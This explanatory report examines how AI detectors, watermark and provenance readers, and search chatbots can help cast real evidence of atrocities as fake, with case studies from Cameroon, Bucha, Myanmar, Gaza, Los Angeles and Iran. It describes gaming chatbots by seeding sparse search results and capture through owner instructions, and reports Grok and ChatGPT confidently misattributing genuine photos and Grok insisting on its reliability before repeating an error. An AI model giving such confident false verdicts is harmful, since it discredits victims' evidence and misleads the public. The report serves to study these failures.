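# How AI verification tools can be used to discredit authentic evidence of state abuses

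## What the tools are and how a true recording gets called false

In early March 2026 Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of graves freshly dug for children killed when strikes hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some Iranian opposition accounts abroad labelled it AI-generated. A lawyer and influencer in India told his followers that it showed Indonesia during Covid. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News (2026) showed that the photograph was genuine by matching the burial site to the Minab cemetery.

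People used to settle such disputes, if at all, by looking for the photographer, the place and other pictures of the same event. Many now use software to check whether the file is real. Google has built a check for material made with its own AI into its Gemini chatbot, search engine and browser, and OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all opened public checkers in 2026, according to an overview by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). The term "verification tool" covers any software that people use to check whether a recording or a claim is genuine. There are four very different kinds, and mistaking one kind's result for another's causes much confusion.

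### Four kinds of tool

A detector examines only the file itself. Its makers train it on camera pictures and AI-made ones until it can pick up statistical differences between them. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, a handbook for investigative journalists, explains that a camera sensor leaves fine random noise across a picture, while a generator's output can have a hidden regularity. Nvidia's video detector, released in summer 2026, scores each frame for such traces and then gives an overall probability that the clip is synthetic.

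So the answer is a probability, or a yes or no that somebody has made out of a probability by choosing a cut-off. It concerns how the pixels came about. The place, the date and the event are outside its reach, and even on its own ground a flag means less than most people would think. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine pictures, and suppose that 500 of the 10,000 pictures from a protest are fake. The detector will flag 475 of the fakes. It will also flag 475 of the 9,500 genuine pictures, so a flagged picture is as likely to be real as not. (The 95 percent is not an unkind assumption. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, speculate that in-house detectors might reach roughly that accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them.)

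Young and colleagues also point out that the better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and the more harm its remaining mistakes do. They are mainly concerned with missed fakes, but the same reasoning applies to false positives, where a tool reports a genuine recording as AI-generated or altered.

Unlike a detector, a chatbot with web search, such as X's Grok, Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, interprets what the picture shows, searches for text that seems relevant, and composes an answer from both. The result is closer to a summary of what other people have written than to a measurement of the file. That can be useful when good reporting exists, but in the first hours after an attack it often doesn't, and the search may find little besides posts by people with a stake in the answer. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* gives an example from the same week in Minab. For hours, Grok told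 users that a real photograph of the bombed school was old, and it accepted posts from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence. This is a misattribution, a wrong statement that a genuine picture shows another place, date or event. A detector could not have made this mistake, because detectors do not assess where or when a picture was taken.

Chatbots also combine different kinds of tool. When a user asks Gemini whether a picture is AI-generated, it looks for Google's watermark and also applies "its own reasoning", according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Its answer can therefore mix a watermark result with a guess based on how the picture looks, all in one fluent paragraph, and the user may be unable to tell which is which.

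The watermark reader on its own looks only for a mark that someone added on purpose. As a generator produces a picture, an encoder changes the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that people cannot see but a matching decoder can find. Google's SynthID is the best-known system. Gemini recognises only the marks of Google's own tools, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. SynthID Detector also covers OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

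A hit is good evidence that one of those companies' systems made or edited at least part of the file, but it does not show whether the event took place. *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is a good example of how to interpret a hit. Full Fact rated the picture as fake because it carried a SynthID mark from OpenAI's tools, and noted in the same article that genuine photographs show the Iranian team holding school bags in memory of the Minab children.

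The words "or edited" matter because someone who uses AI to sharpen or tidy up a real photograph may leave it with the same mark as a wholly invented scene. A tool that reads the mark and reports only "AI" doesn't distinguish between the two. Young and colleagues warn that people can exploit this, and they call it a "reversal" attack when someone makes authentic material appear synthetic or synthetic material appear authentic. They suggest showing which region of the picture changed and, where possible, the original beside it.

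If a detection tool finds no watermark, the file could still be either authentic or AI-generated. According to OpenAI's help pages, an AI-generated file may predate the marks, come from a product that does not add them, or have lost its mark to cropping, compression or conversion. Generators from companies outside the scheme add no mark at all. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company's checker draws no definitive conclusion when it finds no mark. Google is less careful. Its help page tells users that a missing SynthID mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, but later concedes that a mark may escape detection after many alterations. A witness therefore cannot prove that a video is genuine by showing that it has no watermark.

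Provenance readers read a record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The main format is Content Credentials, signed data that a camera, editing program or AI generator attaches to the file under an open standard called C2PA. The record can include when and where the device made the file, what edits followed and whether those edits used AI. The reader checks that nobody has altered the file or the record since the signing, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It does not check the file for signs of AI, as IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, tells publishers.

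A valid credential ties a file to a signer, but it does not show that the scene is what the caption claims. C2PA, the coalition behind the standard, says that provenance alone cannot establish that content is true or accurate. A police force could sign a misleading clip and the credential would still be valid. It is also easy to read too much into an error message. Google explains that Gemini may report credentials as invalid because someone tampered with the file, because the credentials follow an older version of the standard, or because the app that wrote them had a bug.

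The absence of credentials also currently proves nothing about a file. Most files have none, and credentials are often lost when people upload, convert or screenshot a file. Asked whether to distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", then says that no one should judge a file's trustworthiness purely on whether it has them. But IPTC hopes that one day the absence of credentials will be enough of a signal that content might not be trustworthy. That might work tolerably for news agencies, but it would work badly for bystanders who have cheap phones or who removed the data because it could identify them. Young and colleagues single out citizens' recordings of human rights abuses as a case where people may have to rely on other evidence.

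### The two errors

People and tools can mistakenly accept a fake or reject a true recording, and around the Iran war both happened within days of each other. Full Fact traced a widely shared picture of the Minab burials to an AI generator, while real pictures of the graves were also circulating. Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-made image of a blood-spattered schoolbag. In *Fact check*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) describe how AI-made pictures of Iran got past international newsrooms, including their own at Deutsche Welle. Chatbots also accept fakes. When Full Fact asked several of them neutrally worded questions about claims it was checking, some answers presented AI-generated political banners as real.

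Raising a detector's cut-off makes it flag fewer genuine recordings but miss more fakes, and lowering it does the opposite. No setting eliminates both errors, so somebody has to decide which is worse for the job at hand. A platform trying to slow down election deepfakes may accept some false positives, but an investigator looking into a killing can tolerate far fewer.

A state accused of abuse often controls the area, the network and access to the witnesses, so if people dismiss a true recording, there may never be a second one. A fake that gets through can still be exposed later. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs from the Iranian crackdown of January 2026 that show only blood on a pavement in Shiraz, because raising the phone any higher risked discovery. At checkpoints, guards searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Such a photograph may be the only evidence,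 but it is about the worst input for a chatbot because it has no landmark to match and the person who took it cannot safely come forward.

Even so, tools should not simply lean towards calling things real, because fakes that people accept can later become an argument for rejecting true recordings. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-made image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as if it showed the January killings. Fact-checkers exposed it, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the exposed fake then helped the Iranian state cast all the documentation of that month as suspect.

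### The liar's dividend

Before any of these verification tools were in public use, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) explained in *Deep Fakes* how a genuine recording could be rejected as fake. Most of the harms they survey occur because a fake convinces someone, but the last, which they call different in kind, doesn't require anyone to fake the event. A person accused of something that genuine video or audio supports can call the recording a forgery. Because the public has learned that software can produce convincing forgeries, listeners who cannot check for themselves give the denial more credit than they once would have. Chesney and Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Perversely, it grows with every successful effort to educate the public about deepfakes. They add that people tend to believe what suits them, so anyone who would prefer the accused to be innocent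 now has a respectable-sounding excuse to accept the denial.

Chesney and Citron doubted that detection tools would solve the problem, quoting the forensics expert Hany Farid's view that technology able to tell real from fake conclusively was decades away. The tools now in wide use are right much of the time, but not always. In Chesney and Citron's original argument, a liar who called a real recording fake could rely only on public scepticism. Now the liar can also share a screenshot of a tool's wrong verdict, which looks like neutral evidence.

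*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that American politicians gained from the liar's dividend when voters read about a scandal, but mostly did not when voters saw it on video. People can also call a true recording fake in good faith. In May 2025, social media users claimed that a video of Palestinians cheering at an aid site of the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed, was AI-generated. Farid found no sign of AI in it. Alimardani and Rigot regard the clip as propaganda made from real footage, and think its critics had good grounds to distrust the foundation, though they were wrong that the video was AI-generated.

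### Error, misuse, gaming and capture

A verification tool can help make a true recording seem fake in four ways. The simplest is accidental error, where the tool wrongly labels a genuine recording as fake and someone who finds the mistake useful spreads it.

A tool can work perfectly and still be misused. Someone may draw a stronger conclusion than its result supports, or fabricate an analysis that looks technical. Young and colleagues mention a case in which a tool correctly labels a look-alike "synthetic" and people then use that result to discredit the original.

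Gaming means influencing a tool's verdict without controlling the tool. Someone can game a chatbot simply by publishing pages and posts that its search will find. This is easiest in a data void, where few reliable pages on a question exist yet, because whoever publishes first supplies the answer. Grok's answers about the Minab school could be error or gaming, depending on whether the people behind the accounts it drew on meant to steer it, and the wrong answer looks the same either way.

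Capture is control over a tool's verdicts by a party with an interest in them, such as the tool's owner or a government that can pressure the owner. That party can use ordinary product settings to influence the verdicts. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that Grok's standing instructions included one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. An academic whom the Australian fact-checkers consulted suspected that this instruction was linked to the wrong answer. This suspicion is not evidence that anyone set out to discredit the photograph, but an owner who wanted to do so could start with an instruction like this one.

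Making a verification tool more accurate reduces errors but does little to prevent misuse. It may even make the tool more attractive to capture, because a trusted verdict is more useful to whoever controls it.

The available kinds of evidence differ in what they can show about these routes. Denials that officials made without any tool provide a baseline for how much of the problem would exist anyway. A case report can establish that a tool misjudged a particular picture and that people used the answer, but reporters pick striking cases, so it shows little about how often this happens. Laboratory tests do measure error rates, but on files of known origin, which may not closely resemble a shaky clip that has been forwarded many times. In large observational studies, researchers can count how often people ask chatbots for a verdict and compare the answers with those of human fact-checkers. Audits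 trace which sources a chatbot draws on, including a state's own outlets, but don't necessarily show that anyone planned this. Laws, contracts and company instructions show who could control a verdict, but proving that somebody did requires more evidence. Measuring how claims that evidence is fake affect belief requires an experiment with a comparison group. Schiff and colleagues ran one, but they tested politicians' offensive remarks, which are very different from evidence of killings.

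## Officials who denied real footage without any tool

### Cameroon, 2018

On 10 July 2018, a mobile phone video began spreading on social media. It shows men in uniform leading two women and two children down a dirt road. One child is a baby, tied to a woman's back. The men accuse the women of involvement with Boko Haram, the Islamist armed group from neighbouring Nigeria, then blindfold the captives and fire 22 shots. Mail & Guardian's *Cameroon to probe 'army atrocities' video* (2018) reported that late the next day Cameroon's communications minister, Issa Tchiroma Bakary, called the video a "horrible forgery" and "fake news" aimed at the army. But in the same statement he said that President Paul Biya had ordered an inquiry.

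According to BBC News' *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, the minister said that the film came from Mali, that soldiers in that part of Cameroon did not wear such uniforms, and that the army did not carry such rifles. These were poor arguments, but other people could at least check them because they relied on things any viewer could see.

Within a day, Amnesty International's *Cameroon* (2018) identified one of the rifles as a Galil, which only a small part of the Cameroonian army carried in that area. The minister had taken the soldiers' mixed and casual clothing as a sign that the video was fake, but Amnesty had already verified other videos of soldiers in the Far North region wearing flip-flops and T-shirts. The man filming calls two of his companions "Cobra" and "Tchotcho" and gives their ranks. Rocks, shrubs and terraced fields suggested that the video was filmed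 in the Mayo Tsanaga district. Amnesty could not yet tell when the killings had happened.

BBC Africa Eye, then a new investigative unit, gave the fullest answer after working on the video for three months with freelance and volunteer investigators. Poynter (2018) and Columbia Journalism Review's *A master class in how to verify a video using digital tools* (2018) describe their methods.

The investigators first worked out where the video was filmed. A source told them to look near Zelevet, a small town close to the Nigerian border. They used Google Earth to view the landscape from ground level, and the ridge near Zelevet had the same outline as the mountains in the background of the video. They then slowed the video down and matched its trees, roads and buildings to satellite images, which ruled out Mali as the location.

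The buildings in the video show roughly when the killings took place. One has walls that are missing from a satellite picture taken in November 2014, so the killings happened after that. Another was demolished after February 2016, so they happened before the demolition.

For a narrower date the team used the soldiers' shadows. If a man 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 1.8 metres long, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, and the shadow points directly away from it. At a known place, the sun reaches that height in that direction only on certain dates. With SunCalc, a tool that computes the sun's position, the investigators arrived at a period between 20 March and 5 April 2015. (The sun follows almost the same path again in September, so shadows alone would leave two possible periods in each year. The BBC used them to narrow a date that it had already reached from other clues.)

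The team then addressed the minister's remaining objections, which were about equipment. It identified the rifles as Serbian-made Zastava M21s, which some Cameroonian soldiers carry, and found Facebook photographs of soldiers in the region wearing the camouflage he had disowned. Amnesty had identified the weapon as a Galil, which is similar. The discrepancy didn't affect the conclusion, but a minister determined to keep denying the footage could have used it to attack the findings.

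The minister had stopped disputing the footage by the time the BBC published its findings on 24 September. Weeks earlier, in August, the government had announced the arrest of seven soldiers. The BBC named three of the men who fired, and all three were among those arrested, according to The Intercept (2018). BBC News' *Cameroon* adds that the minister acknowledged in an interview that Cameroonian soldiers had done the killing. The open-source investigation succeeded as detective work, but Columbia Journalism Review points out that it did not cause the government's change of mind, and it is unclear what did. The case is therefore much better evidence that investigators can refute a denial than that refuting it makes a government change its position.

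The United States, Cameroon's most powerful ally, was slower than Cameroon to take a position on the video. The Pentagon, which called Cameroon a "vital" partner against Boko Haram, said in July that it could not confirm that the video was authentic or that the men belonged to any army. After the BBC published its findings, a spokesperson told The Intercept that nothing had changed. These statements let American officials avoid the subject without denying the footage, while the Cameroonian government was already holding suspects.

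A military court in Yaoundé, the capital, tried the seven soldiers behind closed doors from August 2019. A year later it convicted five and acquitted two who it found had only watched. On 21 September 2020, 26 months after the video appeared, it gave four of the convicted men ten-year prison sentences. Human Rights Watch (2020) objected that the court had published no reasoning, so even a lawyer who had seen the case file could not tell what had guided the judges. The fifth man received two years for filming the killings and sharing the footage (BBC News), though without his recording there would probably have been no trial.

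Tchiroma made the same kind of denial about a second, similar video from the same region, but nobody had gone on trial over this one by 2020. Released on 10 August 2018, it shows soldiers firing automatic weapons at people who are lying face down or sitting against a wall. Tchiroma called it "utter manipulation" and mentioned a claim that another country's army was responsible, according to Realnews' *Cameroonian govt dismisses video on shooting of unarmed people* (2018). Amnesty International considered the footage credible evidence against Cameroon's armed forces. In September 2018 an American official told The Intercept that Biya had ordered investigations into all such videos. Two years later, Ilaria Allegrozzi of Human Rights Watch said the authorities had never announced an investigation into this massacre of about a dozen civilians, according to The Intercept (2020).

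Cameroon's government has also denied killings when there was no video to dispute. It at first rejected reports that its troops had deliberately taken part in killing 21 civilians in the village of Ngarbuh in February 2020. A military court jailed three soldiers over those deaths only in February 2026, according to Africanews' *Cameroon jails three soldiers involved in killing 21 civilians in 2020* (2026). Blaming too much on the phrase "fake news" would therefore be a mistake, because a government that routinely denies abuses will do so whether or not there is a video to call fake.

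Tchiroma later came close to admitting this. Reuters' *Issa Tchiroma Bakary* (2025) reports that, while campaigning for president against Biya in October 2025, he said he agreed "100%" that the military had committed atrocities, but that his duty as minister had been to defend the armed forces. He was speaking generally, not about the 2018 videos, and he was seeking votes in regions where the army had fought.

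### Bucha, 2022

Russian troops controlled Bucha, a town just outside Kyiv, from 5 to 30 March 2022. On 1 April videos appeared of bodies in civilian clothes lying along Yablunska Street. Two days later Russia's foreign ministry called such footage a hoax that Kyiv had staged for Western media, and said that "not a single local resident" had suffered violence. Bellingcat's *Russia's Bucha 'Facts' Versus the Evidence* (2022) rebutted the ministry's argument that the troops had left on 30 March and no evidence of crimes had emerged until the fourth day, when Ukraine's security service and media arrived. But the first videos were online by the evening of 1 April, and that morning a Russian broadcaster had reported that Russian marines were still clearing settlements in the area.

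The Russian defence ministry's denial looked more like forensic analysis. PolitiFact records the ministry's claim that, in footage from a car driving through the town, one corpse moves its arm and another sits up in the rear-view mirror. Someone who watches the clip after reading that may well see both movements. Slow playback shows that the moving "arm" is a mark on the windscreen, probably a drop of water, passing across the body. The people who spread the claim had cut out the moments before and after, so their viewers could not see the mark arrive or leave. The second corpse appears to sit up because the mirror distorts everything in it, including the buildings behind the body, which also bend.

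The journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Monitoring explained most of this on the day of the ministry's post, drawing on work by the group Aurora Intel. The forensics expert Hany Farid agreed, telling the Associated Press that the mirror image was too distorted for anyone to plausibly claim that the body moved (Lajka and Tulp, *Not Real News*). An expert who examined the clip frame by frame for DW found no movement.

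Satellite images were stronger evidence because they predated the argument about the street. The New York Times compared images from the company Maxar in *Satellite images show bodies lay in Bucha for weeks despite Russian claims* (2022), published in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Dark objects the size of a human body appear on the street between 9 and 11 March and stay there for more than three weeks. At least 11 of them lie exactly where a local councillor's video of 2 April shows bodies. *Satellite images show bodies in Bucha for weeks, rebutting Moscow claim* reports that several of the bodies that journalists from the news agency AFP photographed on the street the same day match a Maxar image of 19 March. Centre for Information Resilience's *Disinformation & Denial* adds an image of 21 March from a different company, Planet, that shows the same pattern.

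These pictures show when the bodies were there, and therefore which army held the town at the time, but not who killed each person. The Times noted that some of the dead lay beside what looked like an impact crater.

Russian officials and pro-Russian accounts then tried to discredit the satellite pictures. A Telegram channel called Rybar used the same technique as the BBC in Cameroon and argued that the shadows in the 19 March image did not match nine o'clock in the morning. The mismatch arose because the time given for the image, 09:08, was in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind Bucha. At 11:08 local time the sun stood a little east of south, at 161 degrees, which fits the shadows. WarOnFakes, a self-described fact-checking site, repeated Rybar's claim and added that Maxar's online archive had no image from that date. The site had searched with a filter that excluded pictures taken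 at certain angles, and the image appears once the filter is changed. Both mistakes could have been honest. Russian embassies and consulates in several countries shared the site's work, and the Centre for Information Resilience needed several screenshots and an explanation of the time difference to correct two short claims.

Russia also threatened people who repeated the accusation. Soon after Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov spoke of "video fakes" on 4 April, federal investigators said they would pursue people who spread claims that Russian soldiers had murdered civilians in Bucha. By the end of October 2022, the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) had documented the killings of 73 civilians in the town and was checking another 105, according to its *Killings of Civilians* (2022). The office found no indication that Russia had begun to investigate its own forces.

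The denial continues more than four years later. On 17 September 2026 a body calling itself an international public tribunal presented a new report in Moscow. *莫斯科发布揭露布查事件造假的报告* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, covers it approvingly. The tribunal's chairman said that Ukraine had passed off soldiers killed in combat, people killed by shelling and elderly people who died of illness as murdered civilians. The last two claims at least concern a real difficulty, since many people die in a war zone without being murdered. But in 2022 the UN office had already determined that hundreds of the civilians found dead in the three regions it studied had died in the fighting, of natural causes or from the war's indirect effects, and it had separately counted those it had reasonable grounds to believe Russian forces had killed unlawfully.

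In the same week, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman accused the UN of failing to supply a list of the Bucha dead, according to *russia’s crimes in Bucha* (Slychko, 2026), which was published by a Ukrainian state body and so comes from a party to the war. European Commission (2023) describes how pro-Kremlin outlets turned "fake Bucha" into a template for dismissing later atrocities. The Commission is not neutral on this war either, but the statements of September 2026 are consistent with its account. Ukraine is still investigating the killings. Its investigators have named the commander of a reconnaissance platoon from the Russian city of Pskov as a suspect, according to Джулай, in *Убивства в Бучі* ("Killings in Bucha").

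### Gabon, 2019

In Gabon, some people refused to believe a genuine video released by the government. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia. Officials were evasive about his health, and the public did not see him for weeks. At New Year, his government released a recorded address from Morocco, where he was recovering. He looked stiff and hardly blinked, and some of his opponents called the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and announced that they were taking over the country. Their leader said the address had strengthened doubts about the president's ability to carry out his duties. Loyal forces put down the attempt within hours. MIT Technology Review reported later that year that forensic analysis had found no sign of manipulation, and the stroke is enough to explain Bongo's appearance.

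The evidence doesn't establish that a deepfake rumour set off the coup attempt, as some accounts claim. The soldiers' stated complaint was that the president was unfit to govern, which someone could conclude from the video while believing it was real. The episode does show that secrecy can destroy the value of a genuine recording. Bongo's officials had told people so little for so long that a real video of him no longer reassured them. No abuse was at issue, but the case is evidence that doubt about video doesn't always favour those in power.

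### Denials that name AI

On 2 September 2025 a reporter asked President Donald Trump about footage of someone throwing things out of an upper window of the White House. "No, that's probably AI", he said, although his press team had already indicated to reporters that the video was real. He added, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." In *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, an Associated Press report, Kellman (2025) compares the remark with older scandals in which politicians caught on tape apologised. The window video was trivial, and Trump may have been half joking, but he was describing the liar's dividend as someone who could benefit from it.

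On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, questioned a much graver video. The Trump administration had released footage that it said showed an American strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean, targeting a Venezuelan gang and killing 11 people. Ñáñez wrote on Telegram that the video was very likely AI-made and described "almost cartoonish animation". This reverses the pattern of Cameroon and Bucha, because the government that said it had done the killing published the footage, and a hostile government called it fake.

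Ñáñez's statement begins "Based on the video provided", which sounds rather like a chatbot's reply. Kellman attributes the judgement to the minister alone. If Ñáñez copied the statement from a chatbot, he used a tool to deny the footage.

Claims like these are harder to answer than Tchiroma's were. He said that the rifles and uniforms were wrong and that the place was Mali, and investigators could check each of those statements. "Probably AI" includes no details to check. It requires no knowledge of the event and can be said of any video, as Iranian officials found with footage of protests. The person defending the recording has to show that no software made it, which means accounting for the whole history of a file that may have passed through hundreds of phones.

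### Speed, access and the burden of proof

In both Cameroon and Ukraine, the denial came within about two days of the first footage. Amnesty partly answered Tchiroma in one day, and Sardarizadeh explained the drop on the windscreen within hours, but these early answers mainly showed that the officials' reasons were bad. It took the BBC until late September to establish what had happened in Cameroon, and the UN until December to do so for Ukraine. An official can deny footage before looking into it, so the denial will nearly always reach the public before the full account does.

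How long the full account takes depends heavily on who controls the area. The Cameroonian army was operating around Zelevet, and the BBC team worked largely from satellite pictures and Facebook. In Bucha the accused army had left, so dozens of reporters could photograph the same bodies from different sides, and UN staff could interview witnesses in person. Such access is unusual. If Russian troops had stayed until the summer, the satellite pictures would still have shown dark shapes on a street, but there might have been no photographs from the ground to match them with.

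In each of these cases, the officials also acted as though only the other side had to prove anything. Tchiroma did not have to produce the Malian soldiers he blamed. Russian officials did not withdraw the charge of staging when the claim about moving corpses was debunked. They and their supporters went on to challenge the dates of the satellite pictures, then the company that supplied them, and eventually the UN's list of names. Each new objection takes little effort to make, while the people who have to answer it include volunteers and witnesses who could be prosecuted for speaking. In Cameroon, the authorities imprisoned the soldier who had filmed the killings.

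These cases don't show how often denial succeeds. They are well known because the denials failed, partly through luck. The Cameroonian video included a distinctive ridge, an unusual rifle and a man calling his companions by nickname. The bodies in Bucha lay in the open on a street that satellites photographed repeatedly. A recording from inside a cell would have no such clues. If officials called it fake and nobody could prove otherwise, it would be recorded as a disputed video or a hoax, and no one collecting examples of false denials would include it. The second Cameroonian video is perhaps the closest publicly known example, and even that one is known only because Amnesty and The Intercept kept asking about it.

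The cases also can't show what the denials achieved. Biya ordered his inquiry in the same statement that called the first video a forgery, so he might not have acted any sooner if his minister had said nothing. Many Russians may have believed the foreign ministry about Bucha, but they may just as well have been inclined to believe it before it spoke.

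## Cases in which AI tools misjudged real pictures

Cameroonian and Russian officials had to invent their own reasons for rejecting footage. By 2021, anyone with a browser could get a reason from a free detector, and by 2025 from a chatbot. In the cases below, a tool gave a wrong answer about a genuine picture, and people then cited that answer in an argument.

### A televised confession in Myanmar, 2021

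In March 2021, less than two months after Myanmar's army seized power, its television network broadcast a video of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of the Yangon region. In it, he says he gave Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed leader, a large sum of cash, gold bars and silk. The army was accusing her of corruption. His voice sounds strange and his lips seem to move unnaturally. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, said it did not sound like him at all.

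Viewers ran the video through Deepware, a deepfake detection site, which gave a 90 percent chance that software had generated it, according to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar's military deepfake a minister's corruption confession?* The score spread widely, but Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that works on video and human rights, warned against relying on it because the copies in circulation were compressed and low in resolution, which makes detection harder. Compression could also explain how the lips looked, and a frightened man reading from a teleprompter in a bare room will not sound as he does in an interview. Gregory thought it more likely that the man had been forced to say the words than that they had been inserted digitally.

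A later MediaCommons essay, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, says outright that the video was a forced confession and that the detectors were wrong. The published arguments for this rely on the circumstances and the weak score, so they are less solid than the proof in the cases that follow.

The people sharing the score were mostly opponents of the army, who had good reason to distrust its television station. WITNESS (2021) notes that they did not know how such detectors work and had no expert to turn to. Their mistake still mattered, because a forced confession is itself evidence of abuse. Anyone who believed the score would think the footage was a computer forgery and have less reason to ask what the army had done to the prisoner.

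### The photograph of a burned body, October 2023

On 12 October 2023, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the office of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted three photographs that it said showed dead infants. People were already arguing over a separate claim that Hamas had beheaded babies, which Israeli and American officials had made and then could not confirm. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of the photographs, which shows a charred body. Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israel influencer with more than half a million followers, responded with a screenshot in which a free detector called AI or Not classified the picture as AI-generated.

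Hinkle had not made the result up. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that AI or Not gave its reporter the same answer for the photograph. But it also reports that the detector rated another photograph of the same body, taken from a different angle, as real, and that four other detectors found no AI in the disputed one. Results also differed between copies of the disputed photograph. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)*, published by ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that AI or Not labelled the version on Netanyahu's account "AI" and a version found through Google "human". In the fact-checkers' test for DW's *AI fakes in Israel's war against Hamas* (2023), AI or Not did not label the picture AI-generated, but displayed a warning about poor image quality.

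The company behind AI or Not eventually changed its finding to "inconclusive". According to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023), the company explained that the image had been compressed and altered to hide identifying details. If so, the attempt to protect the dignity of the dead may have contributed to the false verdict. The correction did little to limit the spread of that verdict. ADL counted more than 22 million impressions for Hinkle's post, and 156,000 for one in which the YouTuber James Klüg showed the same tool giving the opposite answer.

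Hany Farid, the forensics expert who also examined the Bucha footage, gave reasons for thinking the picture was real that other people could check. The table leg and its screw were straight and well formed, details that image generators of the time usually got wrong, and the shadows were consistent with a single light from above. His own detectors also classified the picture as real, though he would not have relied on them alone. He did not claim to know what the photograph showed or when it was taken, and said that identifying the remains was a job for a coroner, so his analysis did not support the story about beheadings.

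Supporters of Israel could have found a wrong result just as easily. 404 Media ran a genuine New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed by Israeli bombing through another free detector, which rated it 52 percent likely to be artificial. That score is inconclusive, but a screenshot of it would look like evidence that the photograph was fake.

### National Guard troops in Los Angeles, June 2025

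On 7 June 2025 President Trump sent 2,000 National Guard troops to Los Angeles, where people were protesting against immigration raids. Two days later the San Francisco Chronicle published two exclusive photographs of soldiers asleep on a floor, crowded together with their packs, and quoted an unnamed source directly involved in the deployment. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, posted the photographs on X and accused Trump of sending troops without food, water or a place to sleep.

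*How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both wrongly linked the photographs to the evacuation of Afghanistan when users asked about them. One of the first replies to Newsom's post asked why the pictures were so grainy and included a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer about their origin. ChatGPT had said they came from a set titled "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)", taken at Kabul airport on 19 August 2021. It cited metadata for that date and said that DVIDS, the American military's public picture archive, had posted the set three days later.

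The detail in the answer made it convincing but also easy to test. Lead Stories' *Photo of Sleeping Troops, Shared by Gavin Newsom, Do NOT Show Afghanistan* (2025) checked all 78 DVIDS photographs with that label and publication date and found neither of the Chronicle's pictures among them. Reverse image searches found no copy from before 9 June 2025. The Chronicle had also verified the photographs before publication, according to TIME's *AI Is Spreading—and Countering—L.A. Protest Misinformation* (2025). It could not say exactly where they came from, only that the rooms looked like basements or loading docks in federal buildings.

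The woman who had posted the screenshot looked into it further and withdrew the claim, writing, "It is now clear that this was not in Afghanistan!" Dirks (2025), writing for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that her first post had 214,300 views within two days. The Hill's *Misinformation rages as protests roil Los Angeles* reports that Grok also changed its answer and credited the pictures to the Chronicle. TIME quotes Grok's apology, which attributed the error to a "glitch". In the same week, Grok correctly told users that a video of burning police cars, which Senator Ted Cruz had shared as current, was from 2020.

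Newsom's critics also claimed that the photographs were AI-generated. One X user drew four red arrows on a blurry copy without saying what they pointed to. Laura Loomer, a conservative activist close to Trump, spread this version, and Dirks counted 341,000 views for her post. Miller (2025), in *NO EVIDENCE Newsom Used AI Image Of National Guard Troops*, checked the places the arrows marked against the Chronicle's sharper version and found only sleeping soldiers. The detector Hive put the chance of AI generation at 0.1 percent.

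That score was a fair answer to Loomer's claim that the picture was AI, but no detector score could settle the Afghanistan claim. People soon confused the two accusations. TIME names Loomer among those who shared the chatbots' Afghanistan claim, although the Loomer post that Dirks quotes calls the picture AI. Farid told Michigan Public (2025) that people had asked ChatGPT and been told the image was "fake", a word that could refer to either accusation.

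A misattribution is easier to rebut than a verdict of "AI-generated" because it gives another place and date. A fact-checker can look for the supposed original and show that it does not exist or does not match the picture.

### Hungry children in Gaza, summer 2025

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the news agency AFP, photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Mariam's weight had fallen from 25 kilograms before the war to nine. When users asked Grok where the picture came from, it wrongly identified the girl as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and dated the picture to October 2018. Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, was then accused of spreading disinformation.

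AFP knew who had taken the picture and had spoken to the girl's mother. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that Grok answered one challenge with "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It later acknowledged the error, but the next day it again placed the girl in Yemen. Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed her in Yemen when AFP tested it, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

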